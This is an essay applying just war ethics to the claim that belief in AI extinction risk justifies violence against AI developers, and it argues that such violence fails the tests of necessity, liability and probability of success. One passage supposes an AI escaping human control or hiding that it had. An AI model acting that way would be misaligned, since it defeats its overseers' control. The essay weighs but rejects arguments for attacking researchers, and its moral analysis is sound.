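# Why belief in existential risk does not justify violence: the argument from just war ethics

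## The argument from catastrophe to violence, and the conditions it must meet

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are common examples. Critics of people who warn of such catastrophes argue that anyone who truly believed a technology could end humanity would be bound to attack those who build it. This claim falls within just war ethics, which concerns when people may use force and against whom. Theologians and philosophers developed just war ethics mainly for wars between states, but much of it applies to anyone who injures or kills in defence of others.

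The challenge returned to public debate in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, investigators found online writings in which the suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI was likely to end in extinction. In its simplest form the reasoning has three steps:

1. An activity threatens everyone's life.
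2. People may use force to defend innocent lives.
3. So people may use force against those who carry on the activity.

Violence here means force that injures or kills people, or threatens to. Attacks on property are sabotage, and whether sabotage counts as violence is disputed. *You can't trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a campaigner against AI risk, favours counting it, partly because attacks on property can escalate and a fire can hurt people nobody meant to hurt.

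The argument concludes only that violence is permissible, whereas the critics usually have a duty in mind, but the two conclusions are close. Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), note that philosophers usually think victims may choose whether to defend themselves, but that defending other people may well be a duty if the burden on the rescuer is not too great. With everyone's life at stake, few burdens would seem too great. Still, nobody can have a duty to do what is impermissible, so the case for a duty also depends on showing that the violence is permissible.

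### The consistency challenge

Some critics argue that the beliefs of people who warn about AI lead logically to violence. One essay of April 2026 was titled "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence", "doomer" being a hostile name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published just after the attack, asks what moral framework would let people who see an existential threat confine themselves to "strongly worded op-eds". The article describes most of these advocates as utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and harm they produce. On that view, it argues, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so even a modest probability of extinction leaves "no logical ceiling on justified action". It accepts that campaign groups condemned the attack sincerely, but argues that their premises give them no right to condemn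 it.

David Klinghoffer, an opponent of abortion, had put the same challenge to his own side three decades earlier. His 1995 essay "Baby Talk", in the religious magazine First Things, discussed the reactions to Paul Hill, who had killed an abortion doctor. Leading abortion opponents condemned Hill but still described abortion as the murder of children, which Klinghoffer thought was inconsistent. If a fetus is a child, he reasoned, then every five years the United States allows more murders than the Nazis committed against the Jews. He imagined a serious theologian outside Auschwitz with a gun, able to free some prisoners by shooting a couple of guards, and doubted that the theologian would hold back if reminded that two wrongs don't make a right. Since abortion opponents were not arming themselves, Klinghoffer concluded that they did not wholly believe what they said. He was glad they were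 not doing so and wanted them to change their language.

Klinghoffer's Auschwitz case is persuasive because the guards are taking part in the killing and shooting them will free people. If the shots would free no one and the camp would run the next day as before, the evil would be just as large, but the case for shooting would be much weaker. The same point counts against The Dossier's remark about utilitarians, since utilitarians especially have to ask whether an act would prevent the harm it responds to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also makes this point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before killing puppies, and answers that no degree of certainty is enough because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

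Klinghoffer foresaw replies of this kind. He had heard abortion opponents appeal to "prudential considerations", and he complained that the discussion always ended there, without anyone comparing the merits of force and persuasion. His complaint is fair, because anyone who says that violence would be wrong even if the danger were real should explain why in detail.

Critics draw different conclusions from the challenge. Klinghoffer infers that people who profess the belief do not really hold it, while the Dossier predicts that some of their followers will act violently. Yudkowsky describes a third version, in which opponents of AI regulation conclude that the danger must be unreal because believing in it might license violence. He replies that the truth of a belief does not depend on what people could use it to argue for. All three inferences assume that violence would be right if the danger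 were real. Without that assumption, Klinghoffer cannot infer disbelief from restraint. The Dossier's worry would partly remain, because people also act on bad arguments.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI and violence tend to conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether force would be permissible if it were, and whether people who speak about the risk are to blame when a listener turns violent. Answering one doesn't settle either of the others. A reader could think the danger is imaginary and still want to know what it would justify if it were real.

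Some leaders of the AI industry share their opponents' belief in the risk, which matters when judging whether it is real. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Serious people disagree about whether to temper talk of catastrophe because it might encourage violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* points to other extremist movements, including the Islamic State, that used apocalyptic visions to create urgency. Klinghoffer likened talk of "murder" in a movement with a few violent members to shouting "fire" in a theatre. Yudkowsky answers that a society would be foolish to let any madman decide which dangers people may discuss, though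 he agrees that a movement's leaders must ask their followers not to use violence.

The remaining question is whether force would be permissible if the danger were as great as the most worried people believe. This section treats the danger as real for the sake of argument.

### What has to be true before force is permissible

Strict pacifists hold that violence is never permissible, so they reject the argument's second step. This report does not rely on pacifism, because most people think a bystander may kill a would-be murderer to save the victim, and they would not accept an answer that only works for pacifists.

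But hardly anyone accepts the second step as it stands. It would let a person under attack kill a passer-by to use as cover, or kill an attacker whom a shove would stop. The permission to defend innocent lives has conditions, most of them familiar from ordinary life.

Just cause means that force must respond to a serious and unjust threat. A neighbour's knife attack gives a man just cause to use force, but loud music at night does not. Liability is a closely related condition. A person is liable when they have lost, by their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others. The neighbour's attack makes him liable, but it does not make his brother, asleep upstairs, liable too.

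Necessity, or last resort, requires that no less harmful option would do as well. If the man can safely lock his door and telephone the police, he may not shoot. A less harmful option can rule out killing even if it is somewhat less reliable. Parry and Frowe compare killing an attacker, which has a 90% chance of saving the victim, with breaking the attacker's arm. Killing still seems necessary if breaking the arm has a 10% chance of working, but perhaps not if it has a 70% chance.

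Force must also have a reasonable chance of preventing the harm it is used against, a condition known as probability of success. In another of Parry and Frowe's cases, a man has already swallowed a lethal dose of poison that has no antidote, so killing the poisoner cannot save him. Some philosophers would still let a doomed victim strike back, to defend his honour or as a protest, but the argument from catastrophe relies on a different justification, which is saving lives.

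Proportionality means the harm done must not be excessive relative to the harm the act itself can be expected to avert. Parry and Frowe illustrate it with Angela, who is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet. Victoria's only means of defence is a flamethrower, so she must put up with the slap even though Angela is in the wrong.

Legitimate authority means that the person who uses or authorises force is entitled to act for those affected. A similar condition applies to private individuals as well as governments. Suppose a shopkeeper facing a robber begs the customers to let the robber take the money and go. A customer who shoots the robber anyway has made a decision that belonged largely to the shopkeeper. Several theorists whom Parry and Frowe discuss hold that a third party may not defend someone who validly refuses the help.

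Finally, the belief used to justify force must be well founded. Parry and Frowe borrow a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a woman hears on the news that a murderer has escaped, then finds the man's identical twin at her door and takes aim. Her evidence is good, so she is not to blame for her mistake, but she is still about to kill an innocent man. If she shot at a stranger on a hunch, she would not have the excuse of good evidence.

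Once the conditions are included, the third step no longer follows from the second. The argument also needs the premise that attacking the people who carry on the dangerous activity would meet those conditions. The size of the danger cannot establish that premise alone, because although it bears on just cause and on one side of the proportionality judgement, it does not establish who is liable, what else might work, or whether an attack would help.

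Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, warns against using such conditions as a checklist. He argues that only necessity and proportionality are strictly required, and that the others matter because they help determine whether a war meets those two. For instance, poor prospects of success usually make a war disproportionate, but a desperate war may still be the least awful option. So the lack of one condition, such as an official mandate, does not refute a defender of violence, who must still show more than a very grave cause.

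### Where the conditions come from

Augustine wrote in *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, around 400, that much depends on why people go to war and on what authority, and he gave that authority to the monarch. In a letter to Publicola, he denied that private persons may kill even to save their own lives, and he made an exception only for soldiers and public officials acting for others.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas turned these remarks into a list. In *Question 40. War*, in his *Summa Theologiae*, he requires the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. He says war is "not the business of a private individual" because such a person can take a grievance to a higher court. He discusses necessity and proportion in a separate article, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, where he softens Augustine's ban. There he allows a private person to repel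 an attacker even if the attacker dies, provided the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than he needs.

Aquinas also considered something close to the argument from catastrophe. In article 3 of Question 64, he sets out the objection that private people deserve praise for killing evildoers, because they deserve praise for serving the common good and killing evildoers serves it. He cites Augustine against this objection, who held that a man who kills an evildoer without public authority is guilty of murder, all the more so because he has usurped a power that God did not give him.

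The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, in *The Second Relectio*, was more permissive. He writes that anyone may fight a defensive war without permission, though only at the moment of danger and never to avenge a past wrong. He even allows a private person to strike first "if there is no other way of safeguarding himself from wrong". A defender of violence against the builders of a deadly technology could find no better text in the older tradition, but the permission applies only when there is no other way. Vitoria also requires careful judgement from anyone who uses force. A ruler's sincere belief that his cause is just is not always enough, since nearly all rulers believe this. He must examine the case with great care and listen to those who oppose the war.

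Modern philosophers usually work with six conditions, which Lazar lists as just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, reasonable prospects of success, proportionality and last resort. He doubts that right intention matters much, and we can set it aside here by assuming that the would-be attacker has good motives. International law gives rights of national defence only to states. It also forbids fighters to target civilians during a war, a rule that states codified in 1977 in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The same year, the American philosopher Michael Walzer published *Just and Unjust Wars*, the best-known moral defence of that body of law. Much of the philosophy since then has been an argument with Walzer, largely through small cases of self-defence like the ones above.

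### Why the conditions bind private persons

These conditions might seem not to apply to a lone attacker. According to an earlier *War* entry (2005) in the same encyclopedia, war "occurs only between political communities", and one person is not a political community.

The history suggests an answer, since Aquinas wrote his limits of necessity and proportion for private persons. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* still discusses the "legitimate defense of persons and societies" in a single passage, and quotes Aquinas on moderation.

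There is also a more general reason to apply the limits on soldiers to private people. Lazar describes a split between philosophers who think that killing in war needs the same justification as killing anywhere else, and philosophers who think that war supplies extra justifications because of its scale, its laws or the political interests at stake. On the first view, the limits on soldiers also bind private defenders. On the second, a private person cannot use the extra justifications, because he is not at war. Either way he has no more licence than a soldier, and possibly less. The schools differ little on last resort in particular. *The Condition of Last Resort* notes that the condition has its critics but is not a point of dispute between traditional theorists and their revisionist opponents.

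The requirement of legitimate authority is harder to apply to individuals. Many revisionists hold that people may defend their rights without a state's authorization, and this is clearly true of a man facing a knife, as Vitoria saw. It is much less clear for someone who proposes to kill on behalf of everyone alive, when almost none of them have heard of him.

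## Who may be harmed in defence, and when

Someone who proposed to kill on behalf of everyone alive would also have to say whom he may kill. Philosophers usually answer that he may kill only people who are liable to be killed, but they disagree about what makes a person liable. The disagreement matters here because people who build a dangerous technology differ from the murderers in the standard examples. Most of them work lawfully, many believe they are making the world safer, and each does a small part of a large job.

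### What makes a person liable

Liability is the loss of the right not to be harmed in defence of others, and it differs from desert. McMahan (2005) explains in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if a person deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason.

McMahan bases liability to defensive harm on moral responsibility. His best-known case is a conscientious driver who maintains his car and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident and is about to kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver to save herself, even though he is not to blame, because he chose to drive knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. Since one of them must now be harmed, McMahan thinks it is fairer for the driver to be harmed. He contrasts the driver with a man whose mobile phone a villain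 has secretly wired to a bomb. This man will also kill someone if he uses his phone, but he is not liable because he could not have foreseen it.

On this account, taking a risk does not by itself make someone liable to defensive harm. McMahan imagines a careful driver losing control and heading towards another careful driver. Both imposed the same risk by going out on the road, but only the one who lost control is liable, because only he will cause harm. Critics such as Seth Lazar think this difference is too small to justify killing him. The other driver also chose to go out, knowing that cars sometimes crash, and it is unclear why only the first driver should lose his protection against being killed.

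Jonathan Quong bases liability on rights instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence, he holds that people become liable when they treat others as if those others lacked a right they in fact have. The careful driver is not liable on this view, because driving benefits people enough to justify its small risks, so nobody has a right that careful drivers stay at home. The woman who takes aim at the murderer's innocent twin is liable, because she acts as if the twin had lost his right to life.

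Helen Frowe, who co-wrote that entry, has studied people who contribute to a threat without posing it directly. In one case based on her work, a woman makes arrows, a second woman dips them in poison, and a man shoots them at a victim. If only the archer could be liable, a victim who could save herself only by shooting one of the women would have to let herself die. Parry and Frowe find this hard to accept. McMahan similarly thinks that an official who supplies bad legal arguments for torture is responsible enough for it to be liable to some defensive harm, even though he never touches a prisoner.

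### People who build something dangerous

If the catastrophic risk is real, these accounts protect AI researchers less than one might expect. Obeying the law does not by itself protect them, since McMahan applies his account to "socially permitted risk-imposing activities" such as driving. Researchers who have said publicly that their work might cause extinction cannot claim that they didn't foresee the danger. Quong's exemption for drivers requires a small risk and large benefits, so it would not cover work with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

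A researcher's beliefs make more difference. Some researchers think it is safer for careful people to build advanced AI than to leave the work to careless rivals. If they are right, their work may be justified, and McMahan holds that a person who acts with justification is not liable. If they are wrong but reasonable, they have an excuse, which on his account limits what others may do to them but does not fully remove their liability. Quong's account may remove it. The philosopher David Clark points out that it exempts people who mistakenly believe that the harm they threaten is the lesser evil, because such people do not deny that their victims have rights. Clark thinks this is a fault in the theory, and he may be right. The verdict on a well-meaning researcher therefore depends a good deal on which theory one accepts.

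Philosophers also disagree about whether a small contribution can make someone liable to be killed. McMahan and Cécile Fabre have argued that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable. Against this, Parry and Frowe describe a villain who holds a victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a share of a $20 reward. A hundred litres are enough to drown him, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems that the victim may kill a helper if he has no other way to escape.

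So opponents of violence should base their case on what harming a researcher would achieve, rather than on the weaker argument that no theory could make researchers liable to defensive harm.

### The arithmetic of a shared risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 researchers jointly add a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, or about 267,000 per researcher if divided equally. It does not follow that each researcher is liable to be killed, or that killing one would save 267,000 lives on average.

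The inference confuses a person's average share of the danger with how far the danger would fall if that person stopped. Defence depends on the second amount, which could be zero. In the bathtub case, equal division assigns each helper 1/110 of a death, but if one helper walks away, 109 litres still go in and the victim still drowns. Similarly, a company that loses one researcher can hire another, or the remaining 2,999 can do the work. The risk stays at about 10%, and it could rise if the replacement is less careful.

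Almost any guessed fraction of 8 billion lives is a large number, so the size of an estimate based on one is no evidence that the guess was right. For example, a defender of violence might argue that even a 1% chance of the post staying empty is worth about 2,670 lives, but that figure relies on a guess that the risk falls in proportion to the number of researchers.

Responsibility is also not a fixed total to be divided among contributors. If the industry hired another 3,000 people and the total risk stayed the same, each person's share would halve to about 133,000, although none of the original researchers had changed what they did. When five people beat a man to death, none of them is guilty of only a fifth of a murder. Equal division also gives a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws the same share as one who ignores them. Parry and Frowe report that philosophers dispute whether causal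 contributions come in degrees, and whether such degrees could matter enough morally to settle who is liable. These objections don't always favour the researcher, who might bear more than an equal share, but they do mean that 267,000 doesn't measure anyone's liability.

The 10% estimate raises another difficulty. If it is right, there is a 90% chance that the work will kill nobody, and in that case McMahan's account would not make the researchers liable, because they would cause no unjust harm. This can't be a complete answer, because most people would let a bystander use force against a man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and aims at a stranger, even though the stranger will probably survive. That case is easy partly because stopping the man prevents the shot. How likely the harm has to be is an open question. Larry Alexander (2011) observes in an encyclopedia entry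 on self-defence that defenders always act before the harm they fear, yet almost nobody writing on the subject discusses how probable that harm must be.

### Replaceable wrongdoers

Appeals to replacement can sound like a bad excuse, since a hired killer can't defend himself by pointing out that someone else would have taken the job. Parry and Frowe describe several cases that support this objection. In one, a gang robbing a bank posts a lookout named Bob, who falls asleep, but the gang would have gone ahead without him. When the robbers threaten to kill a witness, a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others flee. Saba Bazargan argues that Bob is liable because he joined a shared project intending to do his part, even though he contributed nothing to the threat. In another case, only one member of a firing squad has live bullets, but the prisoner can scare them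 all off by killing any of them. It seems hard to insist that he find the one with live bullets.

The reply is correct about blame. A person who knowingly does something terrible is no less guilty because others were willing to do it. But in each of these cases the killing rescues somebody. The robbers flee, the firing squad scatters, and the man in the bathtub gets out. If the robbers were going to kill the witness anyway, shooting Bob in his sleep would be revenge or punishment, and would have to be justified as such. Defensive force has to prevent something, so it matters whether others would do the same harm anyway, even though this makes no difference to how much a person is to blame for what he has done.

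Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be liable to harm that would achieve nothing. McMahan makes necessity part of liability, so nobody is liable to a harm that would do no good. Frowe holds that a person can be liable to more than the minimum necessary harm, but only if the harm is a means of averting the threat. On both views, the poisoner whose victim can no longer be saved is not liable to be killed. Other philosophers think the poisoner is liable because of what he did, but that killing him would still be wrong if it achieved nothing. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, thinks culpable aggressors lose certain rights even against unnecessary force, but he denies that this loss is enough to make the force permissible. None of these positions permits killing a researcher who would be replaced, because the killing would not save the lives it was meant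 to save.

A defender of violence could appeal to the firing squad case and argue that an attack might frighten other researchers into leaving. Even if this worked, it would use one person's death to influence others. McMahan has considered the idea that a person may be liable to greater harm when the harm stops him from posing a threat than when it uses him as a means. If that is right, a killing meant as a warning is harder to justify than one that stops an attacker.

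### Whether the danger must be imminent

The law of self-defence usually allows force only against an imminent attack, meaning one that is about to happen. The rule makes most sense as a rough test of whether force is necessary. A man who expects an attack next month can go to the police or leave town, and his enemy may reconsider. Once the enemy raises a knife, it is usually too late for any of these to prevent the attack.

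As a stand-in, imminence can be wrong in particular cases. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement because it sometimes forbids the only defence a person has. For example, a kidnapper may have promised to kill his hostage on Friday, but her only chance to overpower him is on Wednesday. The killing is not imminent on Wednesday, but she will die if she has to wait.

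Michael Walzer made a related argument about states in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought the traditional legal test, which required a danger so immediate that it left no time to deliberate, was too strict, and he defended Israel's first strike in 1967. He argued that a state may strike first when an enemy has shown an intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when doing anything other than fighting would greatly increase the risk. AI companies do not meet the first condition, since they are not trying to kill anyone. A defender of violence could reply that hostile intentions matter mainly as evidence that harm is coming, and that an accident can kill people just as well. That seems fair, and McMahan would have to accept something like it, given what he says about the driver. But the reply does not show that every alternative to violence would greatly increase the risk,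 which Walzer's test also requires.

The objection to requiring imminence is stronger for AI than for most dangers, because an AI catastrophe could come suddenly. If a system could escape human control quickly, or hide the fact that it had, there might never be a time when catastrophe was plainly imminent but still preventable. This is a good argument against a strict imminence rule, but it does not show that violence is necessary now. Without the rule, a would-be attacker still has to show directly that nothing less harmful would work as well. That is harder to show early on, when there is more time to try other things. A sudden danger is a reason to act early, but early action can be nonviolent, such as passing a law.

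### Last resort in late 2026

People who wanted to slow or stop advanced AI in late 2026 had several lawful ways to try. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause. A public petition to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it had over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it.

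On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published their own petition, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The number of signers soon passed 1,200, and Willison gives it as 1,324 on his weblog.

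People with less influence have other lawful means. They can protest, and employees who see something dangerous can report it to regulators, legislators or journalists. Campaigners can also go to court. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. Campaigners can use this argument in court, though courts may not accept it.

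All this may be too slow, and there is plenty of evidence for that complaint. Druzin and colleagues recall that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in 2023 and none followed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, and the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also opposed cooperating with China on AI, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold talks by November. In October he still rejected joint work on safety, but announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). Even the staff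 letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who expects disaster within a few years could reasonably doubt that any of this will be in time.

But last resort allows a violent method to be chosen over a slow one only if the violent one would probably work better, and the reasons for the slowness suggest that it would not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers of the staff letter acknowledge that no individual lab can realistically slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as applying to countries as well as companies. If the race would continue after a whole company stopped work, it would also continue after the loss of one of that company's employees. A law or a treaty might work because it would bind many rivals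 at once, although this also makes it hard to get.

The comparison also includes other people the defender could save. Parry and Frowe imagine a defender who has time to save only one of two people. To save Alice he must kill her attacker, but he can save Vicky by making a loud noise. Because he can save a life without killing, there is some reason to doubt that he may kill to save Alice. Someone with a year to spend on reducing the risk from AI is in a similar position. Showing that violence is the only way to stop a particular project this year is not enough if he could do as much good by spending the year on a bill or a lawsuit.

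People can also be responsible for having few options. In another of Parry and Frowe's cases, a man destroys his own Taser and then says he has no choice but to shoot his attacker. He seems unlikely to meet the necessity condition. A person who has given up on politics without trying it has a similarly weak claim that violence is the only option left.

Perhaps lawful efforts will all fail. Even then, their failure would not make violence effective.

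### Families, guards and neighbours

Violence also endangers people who have nothing to do with the technology. McMahan (2018) holds that innocent bystanders do not forfeit the right not to be killed, and few philosophers would disagree. In an earlier paper, he considers whether a victim may save himself by killing his attacker's mother, because having a child always carries a tiny chance of producing a murderer. He thinks this is obviously wrong, because having a child does not make her responsible for what the child later does. A researcher's husband or daughter has even less to do with the researcher's work than the mother has to do with the attack.

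When a defender chooses between methods, bystanders' interests count for more than those of people who are liable to be harmed. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan thinks a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than use a defence that would do less harm overall, but to a bystander. So someone who uses violence to prevent an existential catastrophe cannot justify putting the target's family or neighbours at risk by saying that this method would do less harm overall.

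Guards may seem a harder case, because they protect the person under attack. If that person is not liable, the guard is defending an innocent person, and the attacker has made himself liable. If the person were liable, the guard would be mistaken, but understandably so, since he can see only that someone is coming to hurt the person he has promised to protect. Parry and Frowe report a doubt about such cases: it seems unfair for people to lose their rights by doing what their evidence suggests morality requires.

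The remaining claim is that harm to bystanders is the lesser evil. Many philosophers accept that an engineer may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, even though the one is innocent and keeps his right not to be killed. This justification requires the good achieved to far outweigh the harm done. The engineer can identify the five people he will save, whereas someone whose attack endangers the child next door cannot identify anyone it will save.

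## Whether violence could reduce the risk

An attacker who cannot identify anyone he will save might still claim to improve everyone's chances. His violence would then have to meet the probability of success condition, because violence that cannot achieve its defensive purpose hurts people for nothing. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, dates the condition to the sixteenth century and quotes the American Catholic bishops, who wrote in 1983 that it should prevent "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance".

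The condition is also a check on overconfidence. Renic observes that people have always tended to overestimate their chances of winning wars and underestimate the harm, even when their cause was good. But people sometimes underestimate the chances of success too. In February 2022 many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* points out that Ukraine would have failed the condition in the first days of the war. Few people conclude that Ukraine should have surrendered. Perhaps the experts misjudged its chances, but some philosophers think that people can be justified in fighting even when they really have no chance of winning.

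### Hopeless resistance

The best-known example is the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of April 1943, when Jews took up arms rather than be deported to the death camp at Treblinka. They knew they were almost certain to die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". If defensive force must be able to avert the harm, they had no right to kill the Germans who came for them. The philosopher Daniel Statman finds this conclusion shocking, as most people would. He argues that the rebels were defending their honour, a solution that *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) sets out and criticises. On Statman's account, the attackers treated the rebels as objects, and the rebels showed that they were not objects by fighting back, so their resistance succeeded even if they all died.

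Hereth objects that this view cruelly implies that victims who do not fight back lose their honour. Joseph Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, doubts that honour alone could ever justify killing, and asks why a victim couldn't affirm it without harming anyone. Flanigan (2023) thinks that hopeless resistance is not defence but protest, a way of saying "no" to a wrong, and is permissible when it is a fitting response. In *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, he applies this to political violence, including some that sets back its own cause, though he argues only that people may commit it, not that they should.

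Other philosophers keep the condition but disagree about how strict it is. Uniacke's *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014) holds that war requires a reasonable prospect of success, whereas a person may defend himself even if his chances are low. She traces the difference to the authority and responsibility of political leaders. But in a passage quoted in Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018), she writes that a defender cannot justify force as self-defence unless he believes it can fend off the threat to some extent. A private attacker who claims to act for humanity seems closer to a political leader than to someone defending himself, because if he fails, other people suffer much of the harm.

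Frances Harbour, who has defended the condition against its critics, wants evidence that success is probable, not merely hoped for. She also wants decision makers to accept responsibility for the consequences of failure. *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?* draws on her work to argue that the condition makes people consider their moral absolutes in a political and strategic context. But Harbour defines success broadly enough to include morally defensible aims that people can achieve without a military victory, so her version might permit the Warsaw uprising.

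None of this helps someone who attacks AI developers to save humanity. If he is defending his honour, he succeeds as soon as he has stood up for himself, whether or not anyone survives. The billions of lives at stake then play no part in the justification, although the argument from catastrophe rests on them. The Warsaw rebels also had almost nothing left to lose. An attack that made extinction more likely would endanger billions of other people, and defending one's honour does not justify that. Flanigan might reply that a mild protest is sometimes inadequate to a grave wrong. But a protest can be fitting without lowering the risk of extinction, and this attacker claims to be lowering it.

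### Benefit and backlash

An attack could also make the catastrophe more likely, so a fair estimate has to include both effects. Let V be the loss in a catastrophe, r the reduction in its probability due to the act, b the increase due to backlash, and H the direct harm the act does. The expected net benefit is:

V(r − b) − H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. An attack disrupts some dangerous work, which lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. It also makes governments less willing to listen to people who warn about the danger, which raises the probability by 0.1 percentage points. The disruption prevents 800,000 expected deaths, but the backlash adds 8 million. The attack therefore increases expected deaths by 7.2 million, not counting anyone it kills directly.

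When b exceeds r, the case against violence grows stronger as the catastrophe gets bigger. If V also included future generations and came to 800 billion lives, the same attack would cause an expected loss of 720 million lives. The Dossier claims that belief in extinction leaves no ceiling on justified action, but it wrongly assumes that the size of the danger can only count in favour of violence.

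The formula does not show that b exceeds r. If we swapped the two invented numbers, the attack would save 7.2 million expected lives, though that alone would not settle whether violence was right. Because V is so large, H barely affects the total, so whether an attack saves expected lives depends almost entirely on whether r is larger than b. Knowing how terrible extinction would be does not help us work out which is larger.

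The formula is also relevant to a dispute over whether probability of success is just part of proportionality. In a thesis on the condition, McInerney denies that it is. One reason to agree is that an act with b larger than r fails to achieve its purpose even if it harms nobody directly.

### Yudkowsky's argument from futility

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that isolated attacks could not prevent the catastrophe. His first reason is that a superhuman AI could kill people on the other side of the world from where it was built. If Iceland were the only country that allowed such AI to be built, an AI in an Icelandic datacentre could still kill everyone. Driving AI companies out of one city would therefore not protect even that city.

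He then argues that the industry does not depend on any one person or company. If Demis Hassabis decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky expects Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. He adds that no researcher holds an essential secret. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later.

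Yudkowsky contrasts stopping some AI research with campaigns in which small victories add up. People who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if all the others stay open. But he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5% of humanity. The delay would be less than 5%, because the speed of research does not change in proportion to the number of researchers. He draws a comparison with people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They did not attack the owners of uranium-mining companies, because that would not have removed countries' incentives to build bombs.

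One reader objected that the puppies in Yudkowsky's comparison have nothing to do with cancer, whereas AI executives do contribute to the danger. The reader suggested comparing the violence to a man killing smokers so that his daughter's cancer won't come back. This comparison is better because smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't help the daughter.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that others would continue the work, and these are consistent with the July 2026 staff letter, whose signers said that no laboratory could slow down alone. But these reasons show only that r is small, not that it is zero. He also assumes that extinction is close to certain unless the whole world bans the technology. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could believe that a few extra months would give researchers time to find a way to make AI safe, so that a delay might prevent the catastrophe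 instead of only postponing it. The case against violence therefore also needs an estimate of the backlash.

### Predicted backlash

Most of the reasons for expecting a large backlash are predictions. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another post on LessWrong, contains more than a dozen, several of them about governments. Its author expects politicians to avoid anyone associated with a violent movement, and officials to treat AI safety as a security threat, so that decisions move from public debate to classified meetings. The author also thinks China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably stop dealing with the movement. That could destroy the chance of an agreement between China and the United States, which may be the only way to get reliable limits on AI.

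David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against the risk, similarly expects that attacks would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. He also thinks violence would turn AI into a national security issue, making public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

AI companies might react badly too. According to the LessWrong post, executives who feared for their lives would probably hurry to finish their work instead of pausing it. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and keep research secret. They might also become suspicious of employees who raised concerns, although those employees are often best placed to notice a danger. Cautious researchers might stay out of the field, leaving it to people more comfortable with risk. Opponents could also stage an attack and blame it on the movement.

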